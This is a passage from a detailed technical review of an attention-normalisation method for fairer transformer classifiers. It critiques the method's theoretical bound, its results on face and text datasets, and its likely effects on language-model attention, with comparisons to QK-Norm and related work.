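The method works well in the first two examples, and the absolute values help a little when the groups are unequal. In the third example, the groups have the same average but women vary more. Their coordinates are further from zero on average, so taking absolute values turns the difference in spread into a new difference in average logits.

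Finding out how often trained networks resemble the third example would require measuring them, and Lu and colleagues report no measurements of δ before or after applying their method. They did train a version without absolute values, which is better evidence than the theorem on whether absolute values help.

### From logits to attention weights and outputs

Even a δ of zero would not ensure equal attention, because δ compares average logits and the softmax does not preserve averages. Suppose a head distributes attention over ten tokens, nine of which always have a logit of 0. For men, the tenth token's logit is also always 0, so it gets 10% of the attention. For women, its logit is 3 in half of the examples and −3 in the other half. The average logit is 0 for both groups, but the token gets 69% of the attention in half of the women's examples and 0.6% in the rest, an average of 35%.

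Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, provide a formula for this effect. They wanted to predict which stored tokens a language model would need later, so that it could discard the others and save memory. For a fixed key k and normally distributed queries with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the average of e to the power of the logit is

exp( μ·k/√d + kᵀΣk/(2d) )

The first term in the exponent is the average logit, and the second is half the logit's variance. The theorem covers only the first term, but two groups with the same average logit can still differ in how strongly a token competes for attention if the logit varies more in one group.

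Conversely, a large δ may have no effect on attention. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved that adding the same vector to every key does not change attention, because it shifts all of a query's logits equally. To check this, they used random numbers between −5 and 5 in place of the constant that each layer of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, adds to its keys. Accuracy on a sentiment classification test stayed at 96.4%, but it fell to 70.1% when they did the same to the constants added to the queries.

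Some of the reduction in δ from standardisation may therefore be irrelevant. Suppose one coordinate of the query averages 3 for women and 1 for men, while the same coordinate of every key averages 10 in both groups. With d = 64, this coordinate contributes (30 − 10)/8 = 2.5 to δ. Subtracting 10 from every key removes this contribution but doesn't change any attention weights. The subtraction does matter in the full method, because it determines where the absolute values fold the distribution.

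Even if attention weights were equal across groups, the outputs could differ because the values can differ between groups. Devoto and colleagues measure a token's effect on an attention layer's output as its attention weight multiplied by the length of its value vector, after the layer's final matrix has transformed that vector. The theorem concerns only the logits used to compute the attention weights.

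It is also unclear whether δ should be zero. It averages over everyone in a group, regardless of their target label, which makes it similar to demographic parity. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so a head that gave blond people a high logit regardless of gender would still have a higher average logit for women. Removing that difference could make the classifier worse at its task without narrowing the equal opportunity gap, which compares blond men with blond women.

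### Other operations that limit δ

Any operation that limits the size of the logits also limits δ, so a limit on δ is easy to obtain. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes language models that replace each attention logit with 50 × tanh(logit/50), which lies between −50 and 50. Any two groups' average logits in these models can therefore differ by at most 100, whatever the groups' sizes. This limit is stricter than the published limit of 359 for groups as unequal as those in MultiNLI, although the cap on logits has nothing to do with fairness.

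QK-Norm, which many large language models use to stabilise training, rescales each query and key to a fixed length and gives an even tighter bound. If that length is √d, no logit can exceed √d in size, so the averages differ by at most 2√d, or 16 when d = 64. At the extreme, setting all queries to zero makes δ exactly zero, but the head then gives every token the same attention and can no longer select anything.

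Ordinary attention also differs less from normalised attention than the word "unbounded" suggests. Veličković and colleagues proved that in a trained transformer with a finite vocabulary, the logits in every head stay within fixed limits that depend on the network's parameters, however long the text. They showed that the gap between a head's highest and lowest logit is at most twice the product of four numbers: the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector, and the lengths of the longest vectors that enter each matrix.

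Lu and colleagues can claim that their limit holds for any parameters, so training cannot weaken it. This has some practical value because logits sometimes grow out of control. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes earlier findings that the largest attention logit can rise steadily during training, often almost linearly, until attention becomes too concentrated. But this is a stability problem, and a model can have it whether or not it treats social groups differently.

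### Are the assumptions realistic?

To support the assumption of normal distributions, Lu and colleagues trained an ordinary vision transformer on CelebA and took the CLS token's query and the tenth token's key from its last layer. They picked one coordinate of each at random and plotted its distribution separately for men and women. Two coordinates from one image model are a small sample, but Devoto and colleagues also found roughly normal queries in modern language models, including Llama 3.1-8B, though they did not separate the queries by social group. The assumption matters little, though, because the tighter limits don't require it.

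The independence assumption is harder to defend. Lu and colleagues cite Vaswani and colleagues, who assumed independent coordinates only to illustrate why dot products grow with d and did not claim that the assumption holds in trained networks. By the last layer, the CLS token's query contains information about the whole image, and the keys of individual patches may too. Bright blond hair in a photograph could easily shift the query and keys together. Plots of one coordinate at a time cannot reveal this dependence. If the dependence differs between groups, it adds a term to δ that the published proof leaves out, although the second-moment limit still holds.

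The restriction to two groups matters more for attributes such as race or religion. Lu and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their approach. Suppose that three groups of equal size have almost no internal variation, and that standardisation puts them at −1.22, 0 and +1.22 for both query and key. The average products of query and key are then 1.5, 0 and 1.5. With 64 coordinates, the middle group's average logit is 12 lower than the other groups', and taking absolute values does not change this. The second-moment limit extends to any number of groups, but for a religion that makes up 1% of the data, the limit is 100 per coordinate, or 800 for the whole head.

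Lu and colleagues support the theorem with a prediction that came true. The limit is lowest for equal groups and rises as they become more unequal, and on MultiNLI their method improved fairness less than a competing method did. They attribute the smaller improvement to the base rates. They also describe the limit as proportional to 1/λ0 + 1/λ1, but this is only approximately right. From equal groups to the MultiNLI split, the sum grows 3.8-fold and the limit grows 5-fold.

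The result fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it. A higher limit permits a larger difference in attention without implying one, and the theorem implies nothing about how well the competing method should do. The tighter limits also rise when groups are unequal, as does the remaining difference in the simple example with 90% women. That example explains the weaker result more directly than the published limit does, because it concerns the remaining difference itself.

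## What did the tests on classifiers find?

Lu and colleagues tested their method on two collections of face photographs and two of texts. In all six main comparisons, it gave a smaller average equalised odds gap than ordinary training and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The demographic parity gap changed little in most comparisons and rose in one. Only one of the text collections concerns a protected attribute, and independent tests of the method are scarce.

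### The design

The classifier had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute. In UTK, a smaller collection of faces, it had to recognise gender, with race as the protected attribute. Because the method assumes two groups, Lu and colleagues divided people into white and not white, which could hide differences among the many groups classed as not white. They shrank all photographs to 64 × 64 pixels.

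The text tests used HateXplain, where the classifier separates normal posts from hateful or offensive ones, and MultiNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both tests used BERT Base (110 million parameters) and BERT Large.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. The comparison also included five methods that, like the new one, aim for fairness without using group labels in training:

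- DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss on the examples the classifier handles worst.
- ARL (adversarially reweighted learning) uses a second network to find examples with high losses and give them more weight.
- KD (knowledge distillation) trains the classifier partly on the probabilities that a larger network assigns to the labels.
- JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a network, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first network got wrong.
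- LfF (Learning from Failure) trains a deliberately biased network alongside a second one that concentrates on examples that contradict the bias.

The text tests include only DRO and JTT, because the other three methods need an extra network that is hard to match to a pre-trained BERT. Lu and colleagues trained every classifier three times and reported the mean and standard deviation. They tuned DRO for accuracy, so another setting might have produced smaller gaps.

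### Comparison with ordinary training

Each cell gives the average for ordinary training, followed by the average for the new method. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Test | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalised odds gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 16.92 → 16.34 | 42.82 → 38.01 | 22.90 → 20.43 | 94.26 → 94.06 |
| UTK | 11.55 → 9.72 | 10.49 → 8.46 | 9.50 → 7.76 | 84.26 → 83.11 |
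| HateXplain, BERT Base | 8.88 → 11.30 | 8.55 → 4.74 | 6.62 → 3.40 | 77.74 → 77.89 |
| HateXplain, BERT Large | 12.38 → 11.65 | 5.43 → 5.31 | 5.37 → 3.51 | 79.69 → 79.61 |
| MultiNLI, BERT Base | 47.35 → 47.25 | 18.03 → 13.86 | 13.52 → 12.67 | 81.48 → 81.36 |
| MultiNLI, BERT Large | 47.76 → 44.63 | 14.71 → 10.36 | 10.81 → 8.59 | 84.33 → 83.95 |

With only three runs per method, some of these differences could be chance. Lu and colleagues report no significance tests, but their means and standard deviations are enough for Welch's t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation between runs. By this test, the reduction in the equalised odds gap is significant at the 5% level on CelebA, on HateXplain with BERT Base and on MultiNLI with BERT Large, but not in the other three comparisons. On HateXplain with BERT Large, for example, the gap fell by 1.86 points, but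 its standard deviation was 1.75 under ordinary training and 1.08 under the new method. The average gap fell in all six comparisons, which would be unlikely if the method had no effect.

On CelebA, the gap that remained after debiasing was much larger than the improvement. The classifier's rate of recognising blond hair still differed by 38 percentage points between women and men. If it recognised 85% of blond women, for example, it would recognise 47% of blond men. Judging by the averages, the groups' false positive rates differed by about 3 points both before and after debiasing, so false positives contributed little to the equalised odds gap.

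A CelebA test set of 20,000 photographs contains only about 200 blond men. If the rate for women stayed the same, the 4.8-point improvement would mean that the classifier recognised about ten more blond men. The standard deviations measure variation between training runs, not how much the result would change with different test photographs. The gap could also have narrowed because the classifier recognised fewer blond women, but Lu and colleagues do not report separate rates for men and women, which are needed to check this.

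### Why one gap can rise while the others fall

On HateXplain with BERT Base, the new method roughly halved the equalised odds gap but raised the demographic parity gap from 8.88 to 11.30 points, the highest of the four methods tested. Lu and colleagues nevertheless write that their method was fairer than the others in this test.

The two results are compatible if the groups contain different shares of hateful posts. Take 100 posts that mention gender, 60 of them hateful, and 100 that do not, 50 of them hateful (the numbers are invented):

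- At first, the classifier flags 70% of hateful and 15% of normal posts that mention gender, and 80% and 20% of the others. It flags 48 posts in the first group and 50 in the second, so the demographic parity gap is 2 points. The equalised odds gap is 7.5.
- After debiasing, it flags 80% of hateful and 20% of normal posts in both groups. The equalised odds gap is now zero, but the classifier flags 56 posts in the first group and 50 in the second, so the demographic parity gap has risen to 6.

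In the example, the errors had partly hidden a real difference between the groups. A moderation system should probably flag more posts in a group with more hateful posts, so equalised odds seems the better measure for this task. The rise in the demographic parity gap could also be due to chance, since the gap's standard deviation over three runs was 1.97 points for the new method.

The weak results on demographic parity raise a question about why the method works. The theorem limits δ, the difference in average logits, which ignores the target label just as demographic parity does. If the method helped mainly by shrinking δ, we might expect the demographic parity gap to fall at least as much as the other gaps. On CelebA it fell by only 0.6 points, well within the spread between runs, while the equal opportunity gap fell by 4.8. These results don't support the explanation that the method works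 mainly by shrinking δ, but they don't refute it either, because the classifier's output depends on much more than the logits in one layer.

### Comparison with other methods

On CelebA, the method's best case, JTT had almost the same equalised odds gap (20.26 points, compared with the method's 20.43) but lower accuracy (92.75%, compared with 94.06%). JTT also used more than five times as much energy (936 watt-hours, compared with 172). Lu and colleagues estimated energy by recording how busy the graphics card was each minute and multiplying by its rated power of 350 watts.

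LfF had the smallest equalised odds gap on CelebA, 19.26 points, but its accuracy was only 87.97%, compared with 84.67% for a classifier that labelled every photograph "not blond". ARL had by far the smallest demographic parity gap, 12.74 points, though the gap varied widely between runs.

On UTK, the new method had the smallest average gap on all three measures, but KD was within 0.25 points on each, which is less than the spread between runs. The new method was more accurate than KD, at 83.11% compared with 81.33%, and used about half as much energy.

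The text results are less consistent. On HateXplain with BERT Large, JTT had a smaller demographic parity gap than the new method (3.32 points, compared with 11.65) but a larger equal opportunity gap (13.12 points, compared with 5.31). Lu and colleagues think JTT overfits on small datasets such as HateXplain and UTK because it gives so much weight to a few difficult examples.

On MultiNLI, JTT was fairer than the new method on every measure but less accurate. With BERT Large, JTT had an equalised odds gap of 5.53 points and an accuracy of 82.70%, compared with 8.59 points and 83.95% for the new method. With BERT Base, JTT's gap was 8.35 points, compared with 12.67, but its accuracy was 4.6 points lower. JTT used more than twice as much energy with both models.

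Such results are hard to rank because JTT can trade accuracy for fairness by changing the extra weight it gives to examples the first network got wrong. With less extra weight, it might have lost less accuracy and still been fairer than the new method. On CelebA, Lu and colleagues varied one setting of each of five methods, with a single training run per setting. JTT achieved the best fairness, but its results changed a lot with the setting. They did not repeat this on text, where the differences between JTT and the new method were larger.

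### What the text tests measure

The "sensitive attribute" in MultiNLI is whether the sentences contain a negation, which is not a protected attribute because it does not describe a person. Words such as "no" and "never" are more common in contradictory pairs, so a classifier can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever one appears. The test therefore measures whether a method makes BERT less dependent on a misleading cue. This is useful because a classifier can come to rely on gender or race in the same way, but it is not evidence about the treatment of social groups.

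The gaps are also harder to interpret on MultiNLI. Lu and colleagues define them for yes-or-no labels, but MultiNLI has three labels and they do not explain which one counts as positive. If the positive label is "contradiction", even a perfect classifier would have a large demographic parity gap, because pairs with a negation are contradictory more often.

The gender test on HateXplain compares posts that contain information about gender with posts that don't, not posts about women with posts about men. Suppose there are equal numbers of normal posts about women and about men, and a classifier wrongly flags 30% of those about women and 10% of those about men. Its false positive rate for posts that mention gender is then 20%. If it also wrongly flags 20% of the other normal posts, the gap on this test is zero, even though the classifier treats posts about women much worse.

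The evidence that the method makes text classifiers fairer to social groups comes from a test on one dataset and one attribute, and that test could miss unequal treatment of women and men.

### Training only the added layer

Lu and colleagues also froze the pre-trained networks and trained only an added top layer, with either ordinary attention or their changes. On HateXplain, the changes reduced the equalised odds gap from 6.67 to 2.17 points with BERT Large and from 6.07 to 3.24 points with BERT Base. The demographic parity gap rose from 10.11 to 12.74 points with BERT Large and stayed almost the same with BERT Base.

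This time accuracy clearly fell, from 78.74% to 76.84% with BERT Large and from 79.13% to 76.12% with BERT Base. The 3-point drop with BERT Base is more than ten times the larger of the two standard deviations. Lu and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable.

The loss of accuracy makes the smaller gaps less impressive. A classifier that guessed at random would have no gaps, so the gaps might have narrowed partly because the classifier got worse at telling hateful posts from normal ones. Checking this would require a comparison with an equally accurate classifier that has an ordinary attention layer, such as one trained for less time.

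When all of BERT's layers trained together with the changed layer, accuracy on HateXplain stayed almost the same. One possible reason is that the earlier layers learned to supply information in a form that remains usable after standardisation and taking absolute values, which frozen layers cannot do. The results of the same experiment on CelebA do not fit this explanation. Lu and colleagues used a vision transformer pre-trained with DINO, which needs no labels. The changed layer reduced accuracy by 1.5 points when the whole network trained and by only 0.8 when the rest was frozen.

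The CelebA experiment also produced the largest improvement in any of the tests. When the whole pre-trained network was trained, normalisation reduced the equal opportunity gap from 45.18 to 33.94 points. When the network was frozen, normalisation reduced the gap from 38.84 to 36.33 points, a difference not much larger than the spread between runs. Freezing the network alone reduced the gap by 6.3 points.

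Lu and colleagues conclude that training only the last layer improves fairness, perhaps because a layer with fewer parameters overfits less, but their figures are mixed. Freezing the rest of the network made the ordinary classifier fairer on CelebA but widened its equalised odds gap on HateXplain with BERT Large. It also slightly widened the new method's equalised odds gap on CelebA. Freezing the network did save graphics memory, though the changed attention layer needed about 3% more memory than an ordinary added layer with BERT Large.

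### Which parts of the method matter

To find out what each part contributes, Lu and colleagues removed them one at a time on CelebA, with a single training run for each version. Ordinary training had an equal opportunity gap of 43.04 points. Aligning the values without changing attention left the gap almost unchanged at 43.36. Adding standardisation lowered it to 37.44, and adding absolute values as well lowered it to 36.49, so nearly all of the improvement came with standardisation.

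The last step, from 37.44 to 36.49, is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.32 points in the main test. Absolute values made more difference to the other gaps, lowering the equalised odds gap from 20.59 to 19.47 points and the demographic parity gap from 18.24 to 15.81. The standard deviations of these gaps in the main test were 0.68 and 1.94 points. If runs are independent, the difference between two of them varies about 1.4 times as much as a single run, so the change in demographic parity is within the normal range and the change in equalised odds is only just outside it. Absolute values may help a little, but one run of each version is not enough to show that they do. Accuracy was 0.4 points higher without them.

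Absolute values should also matter little on CelebA. *FairNVT*, a separate study of fair image classifiers by Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), gives the shares of the two genders in the dataset as 57% and 43%. With groups this close in size, standardisation alone should bring the average logits close together under the theorem's assumptions. Absolute values should matter more on MultiNLI, where the groups are very unequal, but Lu and colleagues did not repeat the test there or on HateXplain.

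Alignment did help when combined with the changed attention. Without alignment, the equal opportunity gap was 39.59 points instead of 36.49, and the demographic parity gap was 18.70, higher than the 16.99 of ordinary training. This is consistent with the argument that alignment is useful only once attention has moved away from gender cues, though this result also comes from single runs.

Lu and colleagues did not compare their method with other kinds of normalisation, such as QK-Norm, which also limits the size of the logits but does not centre the queries and keys between the groups. If QK-Norm narrowed the gaps as much, the benefit would come from restraining attention in general rather than from the centring. The versions they tested cannot distinguish between these explanations.

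### Later comparisons

Lu and colleagues presented their work as a poster at ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference, and released their code. Few later studies have tested the method. *FairNet* (2025), which combines a bias detector with a small set of extra trainable weights, includes it as a baseline, but gives "normalizing attention weights or aligning value representations" as examples of what the baseline does. Normalising attention weights is different from standardising queries and keys, so it is unclear how closely the baseline follows the original method.

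Other work on fair vision transformers has not used Lu and colleagues' method as a baseline, so Lu and colleagues' results have had little independent checking. *FairViT* (2024) used TADeT and two versions of FSCL, a form of contrastive training that takes group labels into account. Tang and colleagues used FSCL, FairViT, FairNet and FairVPT. These choices are understandable, since most of these methods use group labels in training and Lu and colleagues' method does not.

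The later studies give an idea of what a developer gives up by not using group labels. Tang and colleagues attached small trainable modules to a frozen vision transformer and, in one version, added a penalty on the demographic parity gap to the loss. For recognising smiles, with gender as the protected attribute, the penalty cut the demographic parity gap from 16.4 to 11.1 points and the equalised odds gap from 5.2 to 1.4, while accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.4%. For recognising big noses, with age as the protected attribute, it cut the equalised odds gap from 22.0 to 9.9 points but lowered accuracy by half a point. A developer who has group labels can therefore get large improvements from a much simpler change, including on demographic parity, where the label-free method did little.

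A second method that uses labels deliberately gives the groups different attention. In *Fair Facial Attribute Recognition via Group-Decoupled Vision Transformer with Mask-Guided Correlation Suppression*, Huang, Li and colleagues sort photographs into four groups by gender and target label, and train separate query parameters for each group alongside ordinary attention. On hair colour in CelebA, this lowered the equalised odds gap from 27.6 to 18.8 points. The full method, which also masks regions that reveal gender, lowered it to 11.7 and raised accuracy from 90.2% to 92.3%. If these results hold up, giving groups different queries can also make attention fairer, and making queries more alike may not be the best approach.

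Such figures come from different experimental setups, so they don't show that one method is several times as effective as another. Huang and colleagues used a larger network than Lu and colleagues, and photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Even results for ordinary training differ greatly between studies. For an ordinary vision transformer predicting whether a CelebA face is attractive, with gender as the protected attribute, *FairViT* reports an equalised odds gap of 14.4 points, while Huang and colleagues report 41.6. This difference between baselines is larger than the effect of most debiasing methods, so only tests with the same network, data and formula can show which method works better.

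## What does changing queries and keys do to language ability?

Kim and colleagues object that Lu and colleagues' method alters attention "without adequately considering its potential impact on the model's language performance". They are right that this evidence is missing. Results with QK-Norm suggest that a language model can learn with normalised queries and keys with little loss of performance, at least on short texts. But QK-Norm keeps the signs of the coordinates, while Lu and colleagues' method takes absolute values, which a simple calculation suggests makes attention much less selective.

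### The objection and the missing measurements

Kim and colleagues make the objection in a review of earlier work and cite no measurement for it. They list the method among several that change a model's internal parts, and they think such methods may degrade performance or lack theoretical justification, especially in generative models. More broadly, they worry that arithmetic on a pre-trained model's attention, such as scaling or masking it, could disrupt patterns the model needs to write fluent and coherent text.

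The method only partly fits this description. It has a theoretical justification, though a weak one, and in the text tests it changed only the layer added on top of BERT, not the pre-trained layers.

Lu and colleagues reported how accurately their classifiers labelled texts, but not perplexity, the ability to fill in masked words or the quality of generated text. Accuracy is a partial substitute for these measures, and it fell by at most 0.4 points on MultiNLI. But choosing among MultiNLI's three labels is much easier than predicting text, where a model may have to choose among 100,000 tokens.

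In the tests with a frozen BERT, the original layers could still fill in masked words exactly as before, because nothing below the new layer had changed. But accuracy on HateXplain fell by 2 to 3 points compared with an ordinary added layer. This is the clearest sign in the text results that the method reduces performance, though HateXplain tests recognition of hateful posts rather than general language ability.

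### What the length of a query or key does

The dot product of a query and a key is the query's length times the key's length times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine measures how well their directions match. In *QUEST*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) explain that the query's length multiplies all of a token's logits, so a longer query makes that token's attention sharper. The key's length multiplies one token's logits for every query, so it affects how strongly that token attracts attention in general.

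The sentence "She repairs engines" from the first section illustrates both effects. These are the attention weights that "engines" gives to each token:

| | She | repairs | engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Query of "engines" twice as long | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Query of "engines" half as long | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Key of "She" twice as long | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

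In ordinary attention, a longer key attracts more attention only from queries that point in roughly the same direction. If a query points the other way, the dot product is negative, and a longer key makes it more negative. Taking absolute values removes negative coordinates, so no dot product can be negative and lengthening a key raises its logit for every query. A standardised key is long when the token is far from the average, so the changed layer should tend to give more attention to unusual tokens, whatever the query represents.

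Differences in key length can also help a model rely on a misleading cue. Govindarajan and colleagues gave a one-layer transformer a sequence of vectors, one drawn from a different distribution from the rest. The network had to find that vector and report its label. In about half of the examples, a fixed pattern also marked the right vector. With ordinary attention, the network often learned to rely only on the pattern. The keys that matched the pattern grew longer during training and drew attention away from the other vectors.

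The QUEST method gives all keys the same length but leaves the queries unchanged. Training with QUEST reached the correct solution in 58% of runs across a range of settings. When both queries and keys had a fixed length, almost no run succeeded, because the length of the odd vector was a clue to the answer. Limiting length can therefore make a network less dependent on a misleading cue, which is also the aim of debiasing, but it can discard information that the task requires.

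### QK-Norm in language models

*Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry, Dachapally and colleagues, 2020) introduced QK-Norm to improve translation between languages with little training data. In each head, QK-Norm divides every query and key by its own length, so that their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. It then multiplies this cosine by a learned number g.

Multiplying by g is necessary because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Without it, no token in a 75-token sentence could receive more than 9% of the attention, even if its key matched the query perfectly and all the other keys pointed the opposite way. Henry and colleagues start g at log₂(L² − L), where L is a sentence length that only 2.5% of the training sentences exceed. For L = 75, this is about 12.4, which is enough for a token to receive nearly all the attention.

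On five language pairs, a translation system using QK-Norm scored on average 0.928 points higher than an earlier system on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Almost half of the total gain came from Galician, which had only 10,000 training examples. The new system also replaced another normalisation step, so QK-Norm may not explain all of the improvement.

Henry and colleagues plotted four attention heads from a separate German–English model, and these spread their attention more widely with QK-Norm than without it. They suspect that this is why translation improved, though they acknowledge that the comparison was not systematic. If they are right, flatter attention can help a language model that is trained with it from the start.

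Developers of larger models adopted QK-Norm for stability, because it stops attention logits from growing too large during training. Tao, Qiao and colleagues name Alibaba's Qwen 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 among the models that use it in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026). Current versions usually divide each query and key by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor that is the same for every token.

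Tao and colleagues trained language models of five sizes with standard attention, with QK-Norm and with their own alternative, QK-MAP. They trained models of the same size on the same data in the same order. The table gives the cross-entropy on held-out text and the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Parameters | Loss, standard | Loss, QK-Norm | Loss, QK-MAP | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, QK-Norm (%) | Accuracy, QK-MAP (%) |
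|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 | 37.75 | 39.91 | 39.26 |
| 370 million | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 | 45.35 | 45.91 | 45.94 |
| 760 million | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 | 50.24 | 49.61 | 49.73 |
| 1 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 | 51.35 | 52.03 | 52.11 |
| 7 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 | 55.86 | 55.48 | 56.75 |

QK-Norm helped the smallest model and made almost no difference to the larger ones. At 7 billion parameters, loss was 0.01 higher with QK-Norm than with standard attention, or about 1% higher perplexity. Tao and colleagues trained each version only once, so a difference this small could be due to chance. They also trained the largest models on only 20 billion tokens, far fewer than developers use for a finished product.

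QK-MAP passes each token's vector through sines and cosines before computing the queries and keys. The resulting features always have the same length, but their pattern changes with the input's magnitude, so they can preserve this information without making the vectors longer. QK-MAP had the lowest loss at every size, possibly because information about magnitude is useful. But the sines and cosines also give the network new features, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

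Govindarajan and colleagues got similar results with a 90-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity was 28.85 with standard attention, 28.62 with QK-Norm and 28.48 with QUEST. In Tao and colleagues' 190-million-parameter models, QK-Norm did better than QUEST, and both did better than standard attention. Which method does better seems to depend on the setup, but neither study found that normalisation made small language models worse at predicting text.

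*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), however, reports that QK-Norm worsens the performance of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on RULER, a benchmark that requires a model to find and combine information in long inputs, here up to 64,000 tokens. This problem could easily go unnoticed in average loss, because most words can be predicted from the text just before them. Tao and colleagues trained on sequences of only 2,048 tokens.

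Another of their tests gave a similar result. They inserted one relevant piece of evidence into unrelated text and compared the attention from the end of a question to the evidence with the attention to the rest of the text. The ratio was 0.272 for the 7-billion-parameter model with standard attention and 0.238 with QK-Norm. With three pieces of evidence, the ratios were almost the same (0.418 and 0.415).

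### Normalising from the start and normalising a finished model

All the models in these comparisons were trained with QK-Norm from the start. Normalising a model's queries and keys only after training would remove information that the model has learned to use.

Tao and colleagues tested how much this information matters in their 190-million-parameter models. They took 128 passages of 512 tokens and, at each position, swapped the lengths of the keys between passages without changing their directions. With standard attention, the loss rose by 0.188, a 21% increase in perplexity. With QK-Norm, it rose by only 0.00012, but this was almost inevitable because the swapped lengths were already nearly equal.

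The second figure also understates how much the QK-Norm model depended on length. Tao and colleagues' version of QK-Norm joins the vectors of all twelve heads and rescales them together, so keys can still differ in length within a head. When they swapped the lengths in each head separately, the loss rose by 0.628 with QK-Norm and by 0.769 with standard attention.

The parameter counts they give are consistent with the 7-billion-parameter model using the same design. Its low loss therefore suggests that a language model can do without differences in the overall length of queries and keys, but not without differences in their length within each head. Henry and colleagues' original version removes the differences within heads, and *Cracks in the Foundation* finds that normalising heads separately makes performance slightly worse.

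Removing differences in query and key length could severely harm the language ability of a trained model with ordinary attention. Exchanging the lengths of both queries and keys in every head raised the standard model's loss by 1.15, which more than triples its perplexity. Giving all vectors the same length is a different change, but it would also remove information that the model relies on.

Centring the vectors could cause further damage, because subtracting the average query removes any tendency shared by all queries to give certain keys more weight. In the RoBERTa experiment described earlier, randomly replacing the constants added to the queries cut accuracy by 26 points.

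Kim and colleagues' concern is therefore reasonable if someone applies the method to a finished language model without further training. Lu and colleagues instead trained their new layer with the altered queries and keys from the start.

### Why QK-Norm is only indirect evidence

Unlike QK-Norm, standardisation does not give every vector the same length, so one token's key can still be longer than another's. The changed layer may keep some of the information that QK-Norm removes, although centring the vectors changes which ones are long.

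A drawback of standardisation is that it relies on batch statistics. Henry and colleagues point out that batch normalisation, which also relies on them, works significantly worse in language models than layer normalisation, which treats each token separately. One reason is that batch statistics vary more in text than in images. Estimates that work well for face photographs may therefore be less reliable for text, especially when batches are small or cover different subjects.

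Lu and colleagues also change only the final layer, whereas language models normally use QK-Norm in every layer. The other layers can still use ordinary attention, and the residual connection carries their outputs past the changed layer, so the harm should be smaller than if every layer used the method.

The most important difference is that QK-Norm keeps the signs of the coordinates, so the success of Qwen 3 and OLMo 3, which use it, is no evidence that a language model could work well with absolute values.

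### How much absolute values flatten attention

A calculation with random vectors, which Lu and colleagues do not make, gives a rough idea of the effect. It requires only their formula and the assumption that all standardised coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.

For one coordinate, q × k has a variance of 1, while |q| × |k| has an average of 2/π (about 0.64) and a variance of 1 − (2/π)² (about 0.59). Adding d products and dividing by √d leaves the variance unchanged, so taking absolute values reduces the standard deviation of the logits over all query-key pairs from 1 to about 0.77.

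The logits for a single query have a standard deviation of 0.60, as noted earlier, because part of the overall variation shifts them all equally. Keys with large coordinates score highly with every query, whatever its content, and this accounts for 64% of the remaining variance. The part that reflects how well a particular query and key match has a standard deviation of only 0.36, compared with 1 in ordinary attention.

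The loss of contrast is even clearer when one token's key is identical to the query. If d = 64, that token's logit is about 8, with or without absolute values. The logits of unrelated tokens average 0 in ordinary attention, but 5.1 after absolute values, because every coordinate then adds something positive.

| | With signs | With absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of logits, all pairs | 1.00 | 0.77 |
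| Standard deviation of logits, one query | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of the part specific to each query–key pair | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Perfect match's lead over the average unrelated token | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Attention to the perfect match among 512 tokens | 78% | 3% |

With 511 unrelated tokens, an equal share would be 0.2%, so the matching token still stands out after absolute values are taken. But it now supplies only 3% of the information the head collects. This would seriously handicap a head that has to retrieve one particular word, such as a name from an earlier sentence.

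Trained vectors are not random, so a network trained with absolute values could avoid much of this loss. It could make each coordinate large for only a few tokens and close to zero for most others. Unrelated tokens would then rarely have large values in the same coordinates, so the logits between them would stay low.

The calculation also covers only attention. A classifier may need just a general sense of a sentence, which an even average over its tokens could provide. This may be one reason accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed. That result is weaker evidence that performance would hold up on tasks that depend on finding one exact word.

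### When a model needs information about groups

A language model needs to know about gender to understand "Mary thanked John because he had helped her". Suppose that a head links pronouns to names, and that eight of the 64 coordinates in its queries and keys are +1 for male words and −1 for female words. For the query of "he", these coordinates add 1 to John's logit and subtract 1 from Mary's. All else being equal, John receives 7.4 times as much attention as Mary. If we take the absolute values of the queries and keys, the coordinates add 1 to both logits, and the head can no longer use gender to tell who "he" is.

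The head would lose this ability because folding the coordinates makes the two groups look alike, which is also why the method can reduce bias. Earlier layers may already have identified whom the pronoun refers to, in which case changing the last layer would do little harm. Lu and colleagues did not test pronouns, so their results do not show whether this happens.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, investigated whether bias can be removed without losing the ability to recognise race or gender from names. They asked Google's Gemma-2-9B to assign a race or gender to 400 first names and to 41 professions. They counted correct answers for names as legitimate recognition, because names often do indicate gender or race. For professions, they measured bias as how far the model's answers departed from an even split between groups.

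They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors into separate features, and switched off 100 features per layer. They chose the features mainly by attribution, which selects those with the most influence on the model's answer, or by correlation, which selects those most active when a certain group is involved.

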